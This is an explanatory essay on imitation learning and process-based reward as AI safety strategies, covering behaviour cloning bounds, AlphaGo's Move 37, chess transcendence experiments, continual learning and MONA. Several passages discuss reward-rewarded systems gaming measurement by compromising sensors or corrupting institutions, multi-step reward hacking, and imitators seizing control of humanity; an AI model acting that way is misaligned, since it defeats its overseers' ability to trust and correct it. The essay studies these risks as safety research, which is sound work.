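# Imitating human methods: how far an AI can go when it is rewarded for human-style steps

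## Rewarding outcomes, rewarding means, and copying people

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, or reward. The people who set up the training can reward results, such as a won game or a program that passes its tests, or they can reward steps they approve of, regardless of the results. An AI rewarded only for doing what a person would have done ends up copying people. This is attractive for safety because people know roughly what people do. It also seems to limit what the AI can achieve, since an AI that copies people has no obvious way to find anything they could not. Researchers disagree about how strict that limit is and how much of the safety remains once developers start to loosen it.

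### The basic terms, on a ride to work

A woman cycles to work each morning and lets a navigation program choose the turns. The program is the agent. At every junction it has some information about the situation (her location, the traffic, the time) and picks an action, here a turn. Its policy is the rule, or the set of probabilities, by which it picks an action in each situation. After each action it receives a reward, which is a number, such as −1 for every minute that passes. The return is the total reward for the ride, so a 15-minute ride has a return of −15.

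The value of a junction is the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Reward and value can differ. A minute on a slow side street carries the same penalty as any other minute, but if the street leads to a fast road, the junction at its end has a high value. To do well over the whole ride, the agent has to choose by value.

Minus one per minute is an outcome reward because it depends only on when the cyclist arrives. She could instead set a means reward, which rewards the program for choosing routes with cycle lanes and avoiding the big roundabout, regardless of her arrival time.

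### What to achieve, or how to achieve it

Textbooks usually advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not to teach it how. In the stock example, a chess program should earn reward for winning but not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, because a program rewarded for captures may find ways to capture pieces while losing the game. Designers can put their knowledge of good play elsewhere, such as in the initial policy.

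Ought, a research group interested in using machine learning to aid reasoning, argues for the opposite preference. It places AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. At the outcome-based end, every component is tuned to improve one overall score, and a component is good if the whole system does well with it. At the process-based end, people judge each component by whether it is the right thing to do given its role. Ought says engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, since they had no record of similar launches to rely on.

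Ought expects most real systems to fall between outcome-based and process-based, and illustrates the range with a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from trades, product launches and hires, scored by the returns that followed. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who examines them with the help of AI tools. An intermediate adviser also imitates actions that people chose beforehand, but when several look about equally good, an opaque predictor of long-term results picks among them.

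Ought gives two reasons for rewarding mainly the process rather than the outcome. First, for many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, outcome data arrive too late or cost too much to collect. Second, a capable enough system that is rewarded for outcomes has an incentive to game the measurement by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the work.

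This is much the same failure that the chess example warns of. Captures stand in for winning, and measured returns stand in for whatever the owners of the business really wanted. In chess the designers have the real thing available and can simply score it. Elsewhere they often don't, and then "reward the outcome" in practice means "reward a proxy for the outcome". (A capture is itself a small outcome, too. Paying for captures is quite different from having a strong player judge whether a capture was sound.)

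Ought concedes that developers could almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system end to end. It describes the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", because end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in vision and language processing.

### How means reward turns into imitation

Process-based training isn't necessarily imitation, since an overseer can approve a step she would never have thought of, but it becomes imitation if she approves only what she would do herself. Suppose she has a list of approved actions for each situation, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for an action on the list and 0 for anything else. When the list is long, the agent has many options, and some other consideration, such as speed, can decide among them. As she removes the actions she finds merely acceptable, and then those she would take only on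 rare occasions, the reward comes closer to measuring whether the agent does what she would do.

The same person doesn't always make the same choice, though, so "what she would do" is a set of probabilities. At one junction the cyclist, left to herself, takes the main road on 60% of mornings, the back streets on 30% and the canal path on 10%. The rest of the ride takes 15 minutes by the main road, 18 by the back streets and 12 by the canal. h(a) is the probability that she takes action a, and π(a) is the probability that the agent does.

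One way to pay for agreement is to sample an action from her habits each morning and give the agent 1 if it chose the same. Its expected reward is then

Σ π(a) h(a)

which is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the agent does best by taking the main road every time, for an expected reward of 0.60. An agent that reproduced her habits exactly would earn 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Rewarding a match with a sampled human action therefore selects the most common human action, and the rest of her behaviour disappears.

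Over a whole ride, the matching reward adds up, so the agent gains by steering towards places where the cyclist is easy to predict. Suppose five more decisions follow this junction. On the main road, she is equally likely to take either of two turns at each decision, while on the canal path she always does the same thing. The main road then gives 0.6 + 2.5 = 3.1 expected matches, and the canal path gives 0.1 + 5 = 5.1. The agent therefore takes the canal path, which she seldom does, because it can match all her later decisions there.

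These problems disappear if the human always acts the same way in the same situation. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a closely related scheme, which gives a reward of 1 for any combination of situation and action that appears in an expert's recorded behaviour and 0 otherwise. He proved that for such a deterministic expert, and under some technical conditions, the learner's behaviour comes within any chosen small distance of the expert's, given enough data. On any task scored between 0 and 1, the learner's average reward per step then falls short of the expert's by at most that distance. He also proved in a lemma that the learner cannot beat the expert by more than twice that distance. For experts who vary, he shows that no fixed reward of this kind can work, because a fixed reward always has some optimal policy that never varies.

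The other way to pay for agreement gets round this by adding a term that depends on the agent's own policy. Give the agent the logarithm of the human probability of its action, log h(a), plus an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the bonus, as *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) explains it, favours policies that choose diverse actions in the same situation. The total is

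Σ π(a) log h(a) − Σ π(a) log π(a) = −KL(π ‖ h)

where KL(π ‖ h) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities lie from the human ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the best possible total is zero, and only the human policy reaches it. In the example, always taking the main road scores log 0.6, about −0.51, and riding 60/30/10 scores 0. The bonus must carry a weight of exactly one. At half that weight, the best policy squares her probabilities and rescales them, to roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent.

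*Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) does essentially the same calculation for whole courses of action. The environment's probabilities (here, those of the traffic) are the same for human and agent, so they cancel, leaving a sum over the agent's choices. This removes the incentive to seek out predictable places, because no detour can push the total above zero.

| Reward at the junction | What the agent learns to do | Average minutes remaining |
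|---|---|---|
| Minus one per minute | Canal path every day | 12 |
| 1 for matching a sampled human choice | Main road every day | 15 |
| Log of the human probability, plus entropy | Main road 60%, back streets 30%, canal 10% | 15.6 |

Behaviour cloning, the usual method of imitation, has no explicit reward. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's next action. *GFT* (2026), a paper on training language models, shows that this is a form of reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration, weighted by the inverse of the probability the model gave it, so a match on an action given a 10% chance counts tenfold. This weighting keeps common human choices from outweighing rarer ones too heavily. Behaviour cloning therefore trains the policy to match the whole pattern of human choices, as the logarithmic reward does, but it measures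 the distance in the other order, KL(h ‖ π). The order matters a good deal unless the copy is perfect.

### Why anyone would accept a ceiling

The cyclist in the table loses more than three minutes a day by having the program copy her, but the program will never take her down a staircase. Because she never rides down staircases, h is zero there and its logarithm is minus infinity, which no amount of time saved can offset.

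*Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the general version, a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. For example, it won't try to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano nonetheless rejects the guarantee as it stands, because a machine that cannot match human skill exactly has to approximate it, and the approximation may do things no human does. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) also points out that the approach is ordinary, since translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy human labellers. He worries that such methods may stop working as they are scaled up, and that developers will then replace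 or augment them.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the fullest defence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a human, and training pushes imitators away from that. They argue that this puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that advanced imitation leads to extinction, and they answer six arguments for that claim.

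David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) is the most relevant of the six here. Krueger starts from the fact that people make decisions by planning. A flexible model that learns to reproduce those decisions should end up with something like the planning process behind them, but it will probably not get it exactly right. In his example, a model that copies a person who plans only so far ahead might learn the planning but not the limit. It would then be a stronger planner than the person, with goals that nobody checked. Krueger says he is quite uncertain how much the issue matters. He allows that small errors of imitation may be harmless and that designers might restrict the model to prevent planning-like solutions.

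Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as follows: "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner that favors simple explanations will settle on the first. They reply that the data rule out that explanation. Optimal planning in the dangerous sense would include gaining control of the world just to be sure of achieving X, and no human has ever acted like that in any context. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like it. A learner also won't easily conclude that people are human most of the time and optimal in a few special contexts, because that is a more complicated explanation of the whole dataset than "these are people".

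This seems right for a learner that weighs every hypothesis against all the evidence, but neural networks may not learn that way. A network could learn all at once that human behavior is planning, and only later learn the habits and limits of that planning. In between, it would be the kind of system Krueger describes. Also, no one has ever seized total power, but hardly anyone has been in a position to, so history is weak evidence of what a person would do with the option. An imitator that never gets the option is safe in this respect, and one with human-level abilities mostly wouldn't get it. The safety argument is therefore most convincing for imitators that are no more capable than people.

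The argument for pure imitation applies to the base models behind current language models, but it doesn't simply carry over to the agents that developers build on them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents penalized for straying from a purely predictive base model.

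### Three ceilings, and Move 37

The claim that an imitator can't exceed the people it copies can mean at least three things, some more plausible than others.

The claim may be about methods, meaning that the agent will never take a step that no person would take. Imitation comes close to guaranteeing this, since that is what it optimizes for. Or the claim may be about results. In the table, the agent that always takes the main road beats the cyclist's own average by more than half a minute, and it does only what she does on most mornings. An agent can also take steps no person would take and get worse results, because most such steps are bad ideas. Finally, the claim may be about speed and volume. A perfect copy of a competent accountant, running a hundred times faster or in a thousand instances, gets through far more work than she does using only familiar steps. Making many attempts can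 also improve quality, if someone can pick out the best one.

The usual example of a machine going beyond human methods is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a retrospective by DeepMind's co-founder, recounts that Move 37 of the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Hassabis credits the program with going "beyond mimicking human experts". According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo had first learned to mimic experts from thousands of their games, then improved by playing against versions of itself, with reinforcement for the play that won.

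Nearly every account of the move mentions that a human would have played it about once in 10,000 times. Google published that figure just after the match, "based on our data". It is the program's estimate, not a count of what players did. A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations, and it presumably reflects what the program had learned from human games. The same player says that no experienced human would ever have played the move, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports.

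If the figure is taken at face value, a reward for matching a sampled human move would have given Move 37 an average of 0.0001, and the logarithmic reward would have given it about −9.2. A perfect copy of human play would have found the move once in every 10,000 visits to the position, with no signal that it was the good one. Commentators who scored each move before seeing its results would probably have marked it down, whereas a reward for winning did not depend on how odd the move looked.

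In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played Move 78, which Google also estimated at 1 in 10,000, and it led to his only win of the match. So a person can find a move this improbable. The estimate describes how people usually play, and a strong player on a good day can go beyond that.

AlphaGo won the match four games to one, so it surpassed Lee in results as well as in methods. It did so partly through the volume of its practice, which Hassabis puts at hundreds of thousands of games against itself. He thinks finding a new strategy in Go was impressive, but that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go itself.

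## Behaviour cloning: what a copy inherits and where it can do better

Behaviour cloning needs only a record of someone doing the task. Suppose the cyclist carries a tracker for a year. An engineer divides the log into pairs, each containing a situation (the junction, the traffic, the time of day) and the turn she took. He picks a family of possible policies, these days usually a neural network of some fixed design, and adjusts the network until it predicts her turns as well as it can. He usually measures its predictions by the logarithmic loss, −log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the turn she took. A turn it gave 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a turn it gave 1% has a loss of 4.6. After training, the engineer uses the network to choose turns rather than predict them.

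Nobody had to define a good ride or let a half-trained program experiment in traffic. The weakness appears when the program takes over from the driver. The log contains only situations that her own choices led to. Once the program is choosing, its turns determine what it meets next, and one wrong turn can take it to an industrial estate that isn't in the log because she has never been there.

### How mistakes add up over a long task

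Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the copy makes a mistake at a step, measured in the situations the demonstrator gets into. Each step costs something between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

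J(copy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The square appears because a longer task gives the copy more chances to make a first mistake (roughly Tε in all) and also leaves more steps, up to T, that each mistake can spoil. In a 100-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, the copy would average 0.1 mistakes per run if one mistake never led to another, but the bound permits an average of ten.

Errors do compound in some problems, so this isn't just slack in the proof. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence prediction problem from Kääriäinen in which each output is the input for the next. In effect, one wrong output makes the following ones wrong until another error cancels it. With the same numbers, the formula for that problem gives about 4.7 mistakes per run, 47 times the naive figure. At an error rate of 1%, the general bound reaches 100, so it no longer rules out failure at every step.

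### Going back to the demonstrator

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which works in rounds. The engineer first clones the demonstrator in the ordinary way. He then lets the clone act, sometimes with the demonstrator taking over for a share of the steps in early rounds, and records the situations it gets into. The demonstrator says what she would have done in each one. He adds her answers to the old data, which now covers the clone's mistakes and how to recover from them, and trains a new clone on all of it. He repeats the process and keeps the clone that does best on a validation set.

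The guarantee becomes

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the clones themselves meet, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If she can get back on course within a few minutes of any wrong turn, u is a small number however long the ride is, and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If a single wrong turn ruins everything after it, u is about as large as T and the square comes back. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert, and it beat earlier methods on both.

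DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available when needed and gives good answers about situations she would never have got into herself. A skilled demonstrator may do this badly because she has little practice at recovering from mistakes. Her answers widen the range of situations in which the clone acts as she would, but they don't give it better ideas than hers, since every label comes from her.

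### A milder verdict on plain cloning

For over a decade these results supported a simple story, in which plain cloning suffers from the square and interactive methods such as DAgger can avoid it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the story depends on the loss. They count demonstrations instead of errors per step. Let n be the number of recorded runs, H the number of steps in a run, |Π| the number of policies in the family and R the most reward that a whole run can bring. If the engineer trains the clone by counting mismatches, the standard analysis allows a shortfall of roughly

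R × H × log|Π| / n

If he uses the logarithmic loss instead, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the length of the run drops out:

R × log|Π| / n

When each step can earn up to 1, R equals H, so the shortfall grows with H instead of H². Doubling the task's length then requires twice as many demonstrations, rather than four times as many under the older analysis.

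The improvement comes from the logarithmic loss, which, summed over a run, equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone reproduces the entire run. Reducing this sum therefore limits the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the run, and a departure can reduce the total reward by at most R, however long the run is. A count of mismatches gives only an average error rate per step, which doesn't improve as the runs get longer.

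Foster and colleagues checked this on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, using demonstrators they had trained by reinforcement learning. They scaled the rewards so that the total didn't depend on the length of a run. The clones' shortfall then stayed about the same on longer runs, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Simplified experiments on generating text gave similar but less clear results.

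The result depends on conditions that human demonstrators don't fit well. The family of policies has to contain the demonstrator's own policy, and the same parameters have to serve at every step. With a separate policy for each step, error can again grow with the square of the number of steps. The demonstrator also has to be consistent. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that this squared growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although a condition much like the ability to recover from mistakes removes it. People do vary, and a network is very unlikely to be able to represent the cyclist's policy exactly. Perhaps more surprisingly, without further assumptions about the family of policies, no interactive method can improve on plain cloning with the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues think interaction probably does help in practice, and that current theory is too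 coarse to explain why.

### Why these bounds are not a ceiling

These results limit how much worse than the demonstrator the copy can be, but not how much better. Foster and colleagues stress that their demonstrator can follow any policy and need not be good at the task. If she has bad habits, a copy that fails to pick them up does better than she does. The program that always takes the main road beats the cyclist's average, although by this accounting it makes a "mistake" on 40% of mornings.

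To get a limit from above, one has to assume that the copy is accurate. A perfect copy earns exactly the demonstrator's return, because it meets the same situations with the same probabilities and does the same things in them. Ciosek's lemma about consistent experts is an approximate version of this. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another essay by Christiano, makes the point about a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng. In that method, one program learns to tell the human's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent trains until the program can't. Christiano notes that the result never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk of hers that the program can measure. (He adds that the expert may herself be working with AI help, which changes what counts as her level.)

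A copy that outperforms its demonstrator must differ from her somewhere, and whether the differences are good or bad depends on where they occur.

### A robot that can't copy exactly

In Christiano's block-stacking example, also on Arbital, the copy's errors fall where they do serious damage. A person is training a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the rest of the time the pile collapses. The robot is clumsier and needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does.

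There are three things that can happen in a trial (a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse), and the human probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. Say the robot stacks slowly with probability s and fails with probability 1 − s. Under the reward for matching a sampled human action, its expected score is

0.05 × (1 − s)

which is highest when s is zero. A robot that always fails agrees with the human one time in twenty, and a robot that always succeeds never agrees with her at all.

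The logarithmic reward with the entropy bonus gives the same answer. It minimizes KL(π ‖ h), the divergence from robot to human, which becomes infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human never does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, about 3.0, which is the lowest the robot can achieve.

Behaviour cloning measures the divergence in the other order:

KL(h ‖ π) = 0.95 ln(0.95 / π(fast)) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / π(fail))

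The robot can't stack fast, so π(fast) is zero and the total is infinite whatever the robot does. The measure therefore can't distinguish a robot that always stacks slowly from one that always drops the blocks. In practice a network never gives an event a probability of exactly zero, so suppose π(fast) is stuck at some tiny value. The large term is then constant, and training can reduce only the small one, by making failure more likely. The formula has no term for slow stacking, because the human never did it, so cloning also produces the same useless robot.

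One way out is to change what counts as the same action. If the engineer records only whether the blocks ended up stacked and ignores the time, a slow robot that succeeds 95% of the time matches the human perfectly, and both divergences are zero. But the engineer has then decided that success matters but speed doesn't, and imitation was meant to make such judgements about results unnecessary. Christiano's fallback is to maximize either the outcome or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour.

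Another option is to change the demonstrations. The Arbital essay on apprenticeship learning describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the agent can't learn to. A program trained to spot the human may rely on the stars, and an agent trained to fool it may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Christiano suggests that the human stop collecting stars. By the same reasoning, the person with the blocks could slow down to ten seconds, which would give the robot something it can copy.

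### Taking the commonest move

Some differences between a copy and the people it learned from make the copy better. Suppose a chess position has one good move, which 40% of players choose, and three blunders, which 20% choose each. A faithful copy of these players chooses the good move 40% of the time. A copy that always plays the most common move chooses the good move every time, even though 60% of the players it learned from blundered. If the result of a game depends on getting four such positions right, the faithful copy succeeds in about one game in forty.

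Engineers usually control this with a number called the temperature, τ. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of one half squares the probabilities, as the half-weight entropy bonus did. As the temperature approaches zero, only the most likely action is left.

Suppose instead that one of the blunders is tempting, such as taking a pawn that looks free, so that 50% of the players play it, 40% find the good move and 10% play another losing move.

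| Temperature | Chance of the good move, three blunders at 20% each | Chance of the good move, shared blunder at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 10% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the copy favour the actions people choose most often. This filters out mistakes that people make in different ways, because each one is less common than the right action. But when most people make the same mistake, the copy makes it even more often and does worse than the people it learned from.

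A vote also eliminates rare good moves, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 or the cyclist's canal path. It always selects what people already do most often. A copy that outperforms its demonstrators this way therefore stays just as recognizable, but it can't find a method they don't use.

### Chess players copied and surpassed

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the voting effect using games between real players. They took games played on the online chess server Lichess between January and October 2023, from a database of about a billion games. They made three training sets by capping the players' ratings, which estimate strength from results against rated opponents, at 1000, 1300 or 1500. On each set they trained a 50-million-parameter transformer, the network design behind current language models, to predict the next characters in the written record of a game. They gave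 the network the moves and the final result, but not the ratings, a picture of the board or the rules.

To estimate their ratings, the networks each played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 (another passage gives about 1450 for the first). The first network was therefore about 450 to 500 points better than any of the players it was trained on. At a temperature of 1, the advantage was gone. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

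Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the low temperature is necessary. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question, a perfect model of the data answers like the average of the experts, and an average can't beat the best of them. To find where the gain comes from, they took 100 games and used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare the move the 1000 network chose at low temperature with 100 alternatives it might have played at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. Most of the gain came from large improvements in relatively few positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play sensible moves and lose through occasional blunders.

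Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 set lacks variety. They measured how much players' choices varied in common positions, and the variation shrank as the maximum rating rose. They guess that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In the table's terms, the better players' remaining mistakes are more often shared.

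That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't exclude another explanation. None of the three networks got clearly past 1500, which may be about as well as a network of that size can play without seeing the board. Training a larger network on the 1500 set would help show which explanation is right. In any case, Zhang and colleagues say the effect gives no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that a human expert couldn't.

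The ratings in this experiment depend on another family of copies, the Maia networks, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020 in work on aligning chess programs with human behaviour. Each Maia network learns from players in a narrow rating band. Zhang and colleagues used the networks for 1100 to 1200, 1500 to 1600 and 1900 to 2000 as opponents for Stockfish, to find out how strong each Stockfish level is on the Lichess scale. A copy meant to play like an 1100 player needs to blunder like one. For the reasons above, a Maia network that always played the move it predicted as most likely should make fewer blunders than the players it learned from, which would make it a stronger player but a less accurate copy.

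Zhang and colleagues also mention weak-to-strong generalization, the name Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for large language models that learn from the labels of smaller or less trained models and outperform these teachers. Voting may partly explain the improvement, but the larger model also has abilities from its earlier training, which the chess networks lacked. The teacher's labels may only need to indicate which of those abilities to use, and Burns and colleagues describe this as "eliciting" strong capabilities. On that reading, the teacher never set the limit on the larger model's performance, so the result shows less about how far copying can go than it seems to.

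### Combining what different people know

Voting works when everyone attempts the same problems, but a copy of many people can also benefit from differences in what they know about. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform every individual in its data: skill denoising (the voting effect), skill selection and skill generalization.

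Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer with the reverse scores. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both subjects, a faithful copy of their writing also scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the material on her own subject, the copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, even without lowering the temperature. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that skill selection requires that, on average, the expert who writes more on a question is better at it.

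In skill generalization, a model answers questions that nobody in the data could answer. For example, one person knows who founded a company, another knows where that founder was born, and the model combines the two facts.

To test all three, Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a web of facts from Wikidata and gave everything in it a fictional name, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. They then simulated experts who each knew part of the web, and trained language models on short paragraphs written by these experts. For denoising, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its likeliest answer, but its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's 20% at a temperature of 1. For selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts,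 concentrated in particular areas. The model came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they had a strong enough tendency to stick to their areas.

Results were weaker on generalization, which was tested with two-step questions where no expert knew both steps. A model with a billion parameters learned the single facts almost perfectly and was also trained on 80,000 worked two-step examples from within the experts' own areas. It then answered 34% of the new two-step questions correctly, compared with about 20% for crude guessing strategies. More varied phrasing of the single facts raised that to 37%. The model got over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step first, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because each step is known to some expert in the data.

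These experts are artificial and their errors are conveniently independent, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to models trained on real text. The order of difficulty seems more likely to carry over. A copy can easily collect what individuals know, and it can also combine that knowledge in new ways, though this is harder. A system that answers well on both law and cryptography already has broader knowledge than any single person, even though each of its answers might be an ordinary thing for some expert to say. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not capture skill discovery, where a system develops an ability that no one in the data had.

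### Copying what people know and copying how they learn

People discover new skills by continuing to learn. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems don't have it built in. A language model, for example, starts each conversation with no memory of the last one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that even a very good copy of people can't pick up this ability by imitating them.

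In Byrnes's example, a deep Q network starts out playing the Atari game Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds of trial and error. A second program, a transformer, is trained to predict the first program's moves throughout this process. An engineer then freezes the transformer's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and lets it play. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves and end up playing far better than anything in its training data.

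The deep Q network improves because its code keeps changing its weights, and each change builds on the ones before. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. Byrnes grants that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would succeed, since it could consider every possible program and would eventually identify the deep Q network's learning rule. A real transformer is limited to what it can compute with fixed weights, which may include the equivalent of a few learning steps. For millions of steps, Byrnes thinks the only practical method is to run the learning algorithm itself, and an engineer who does that is no longer imitating it.

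He applies the same reasoning to people. A model can imitate a person as they are today, and perhaps as they would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning that gets them from one to the other, or at least not well enough to continue it for years into a field that isn't in the training data.

The most common reply is that language models can take notes. A model writes text and then reads it back, so a conclusion it reached late in one pass through the network can become the starting point for the next. This gets around the limit on how many steps fit into a single pass. Some who make this reply also see no deep difference between updating weights and storing useful intermediate results from a very long context (the text the model can read). They think reinforcement learning could teach a model to write exactly the notes that would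 help it most later.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires first absorbing matrix multiplication, but the model has to work everything out from scratch for each new word it writes. Any notes it writes only add to the text it has to work through. A human student would learn to answer such questions in some months because her brain changes as she studies. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't save her much of the work.

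Byrnes's opponents think some set of notes might be enough. They also question whether a model needs to build a new field from the ground up, since one that already knows statistics, computer science and other existing fields may be able to do a great deal of research without doing so. Others object that the argument is about transformers in particular, and that a network with a large enough internal memory could in principle imitate a learning process. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but doesn't think such a network could learn to do it in practice.

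This is mostly a disagreement about experiments that no one has done. Byrnes says nobody has trained the model without linear algebra. Some researchers also claim to have trained transformers to imitate learning itself, and he thinks a simple test would show whether they have. They could cut off the recording while the teacher is still improving, and see whether the transformer goes on to beat the best play it saw. He says the papers he has looked at don't report this test, and their transformers may have learned only to play the game well, rather than how to learn it.

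Developers could also avoid the problem by updating a model's weights as it works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an undated essay, says that no frontier model can do this yet, though it describes recent attempts. Byrnes would count such a system as a real continual learner if it worked. Its progress would then come from the rule for updating its weights, and the people it originally copied would no longer limit it.

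## Approving human-style steps instead of copying them

A program that copies people can learn only from what they do, but people often recognize a good step they would never have come up with. By rating the program's steps, they can teach it things they have never done. Suppose the cyclist has never noticed a gap in the fence behind a supermarket that leads straight to the canal. The gap isn't in her log, so a program trained to copy the log will almost never go through it. But if the program proposes the gap and shows her the map, she can see within seconds that it saves a detour and rate the step highly.

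### Approval-directed agents

Christiano proposed building agents around such ratings in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a version of his essay, begins by noting that many researchers expect goal-directed machines to predominate. If such machines are as smart as people and pursue their own objectives, their goals may shape the future as much as human goals do. Christiano's alternative is an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

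The overseer needs to rate only some actions, because the agent can learn from those ratings to predict the rest. She also doesn't have to define what the agent should ultimately achieve. An overseer who rated outcomes directly would in principle need to be able to evaluate the entire future, which Christiano thinks is probably more than is necessary for the agents people will actually build. In most situations, he expects approval to capture the benefits of goal-directed behaviour while being easier to define and more robust to errors.

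In chess, a program that aims to win plays the moves it calculates are winning, including ones its overseer thinks are blunders. An approval-directed program plays the move she would rate highest. If she can't see the point of a sacrifice even after long thought, the program has no reason to play it, even if its own analysis shows a clear win. It is therefore limited to moves whose value she can recognize, but these usually include more than the moves she could think of herself.

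### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tried it on language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in situation s looks for the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

where r(s, a) is the reward the action brings at once. A MONA agent maximizes

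r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action helps with the rest of the task.

Both formulas take the future into account, but in different ways. Under the first, if an odd opening leads to a win fifty moves later, training reinforces the opening, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. Under the second, training treats each step as a complete task, so the later win does not reinforce the opening. The opening earns reward only if the overseer predicts that it will help. Farquhar and colleagues allow her to put great effort into the forecast, even to run a research project on it, but in general she may not look at what the agent's action led to.

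The method is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent carries out a plan of several steps that earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It doesn't prevent single steps that look good but are bad. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, places approval on a spectrum between imitating a person and optimizing for outcomes. He says that imitating the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, would be safe but "maybe not the best we could ever achieve", and that rewards based on Filan's approval could also go to actions better than the ones Filan would take himself.

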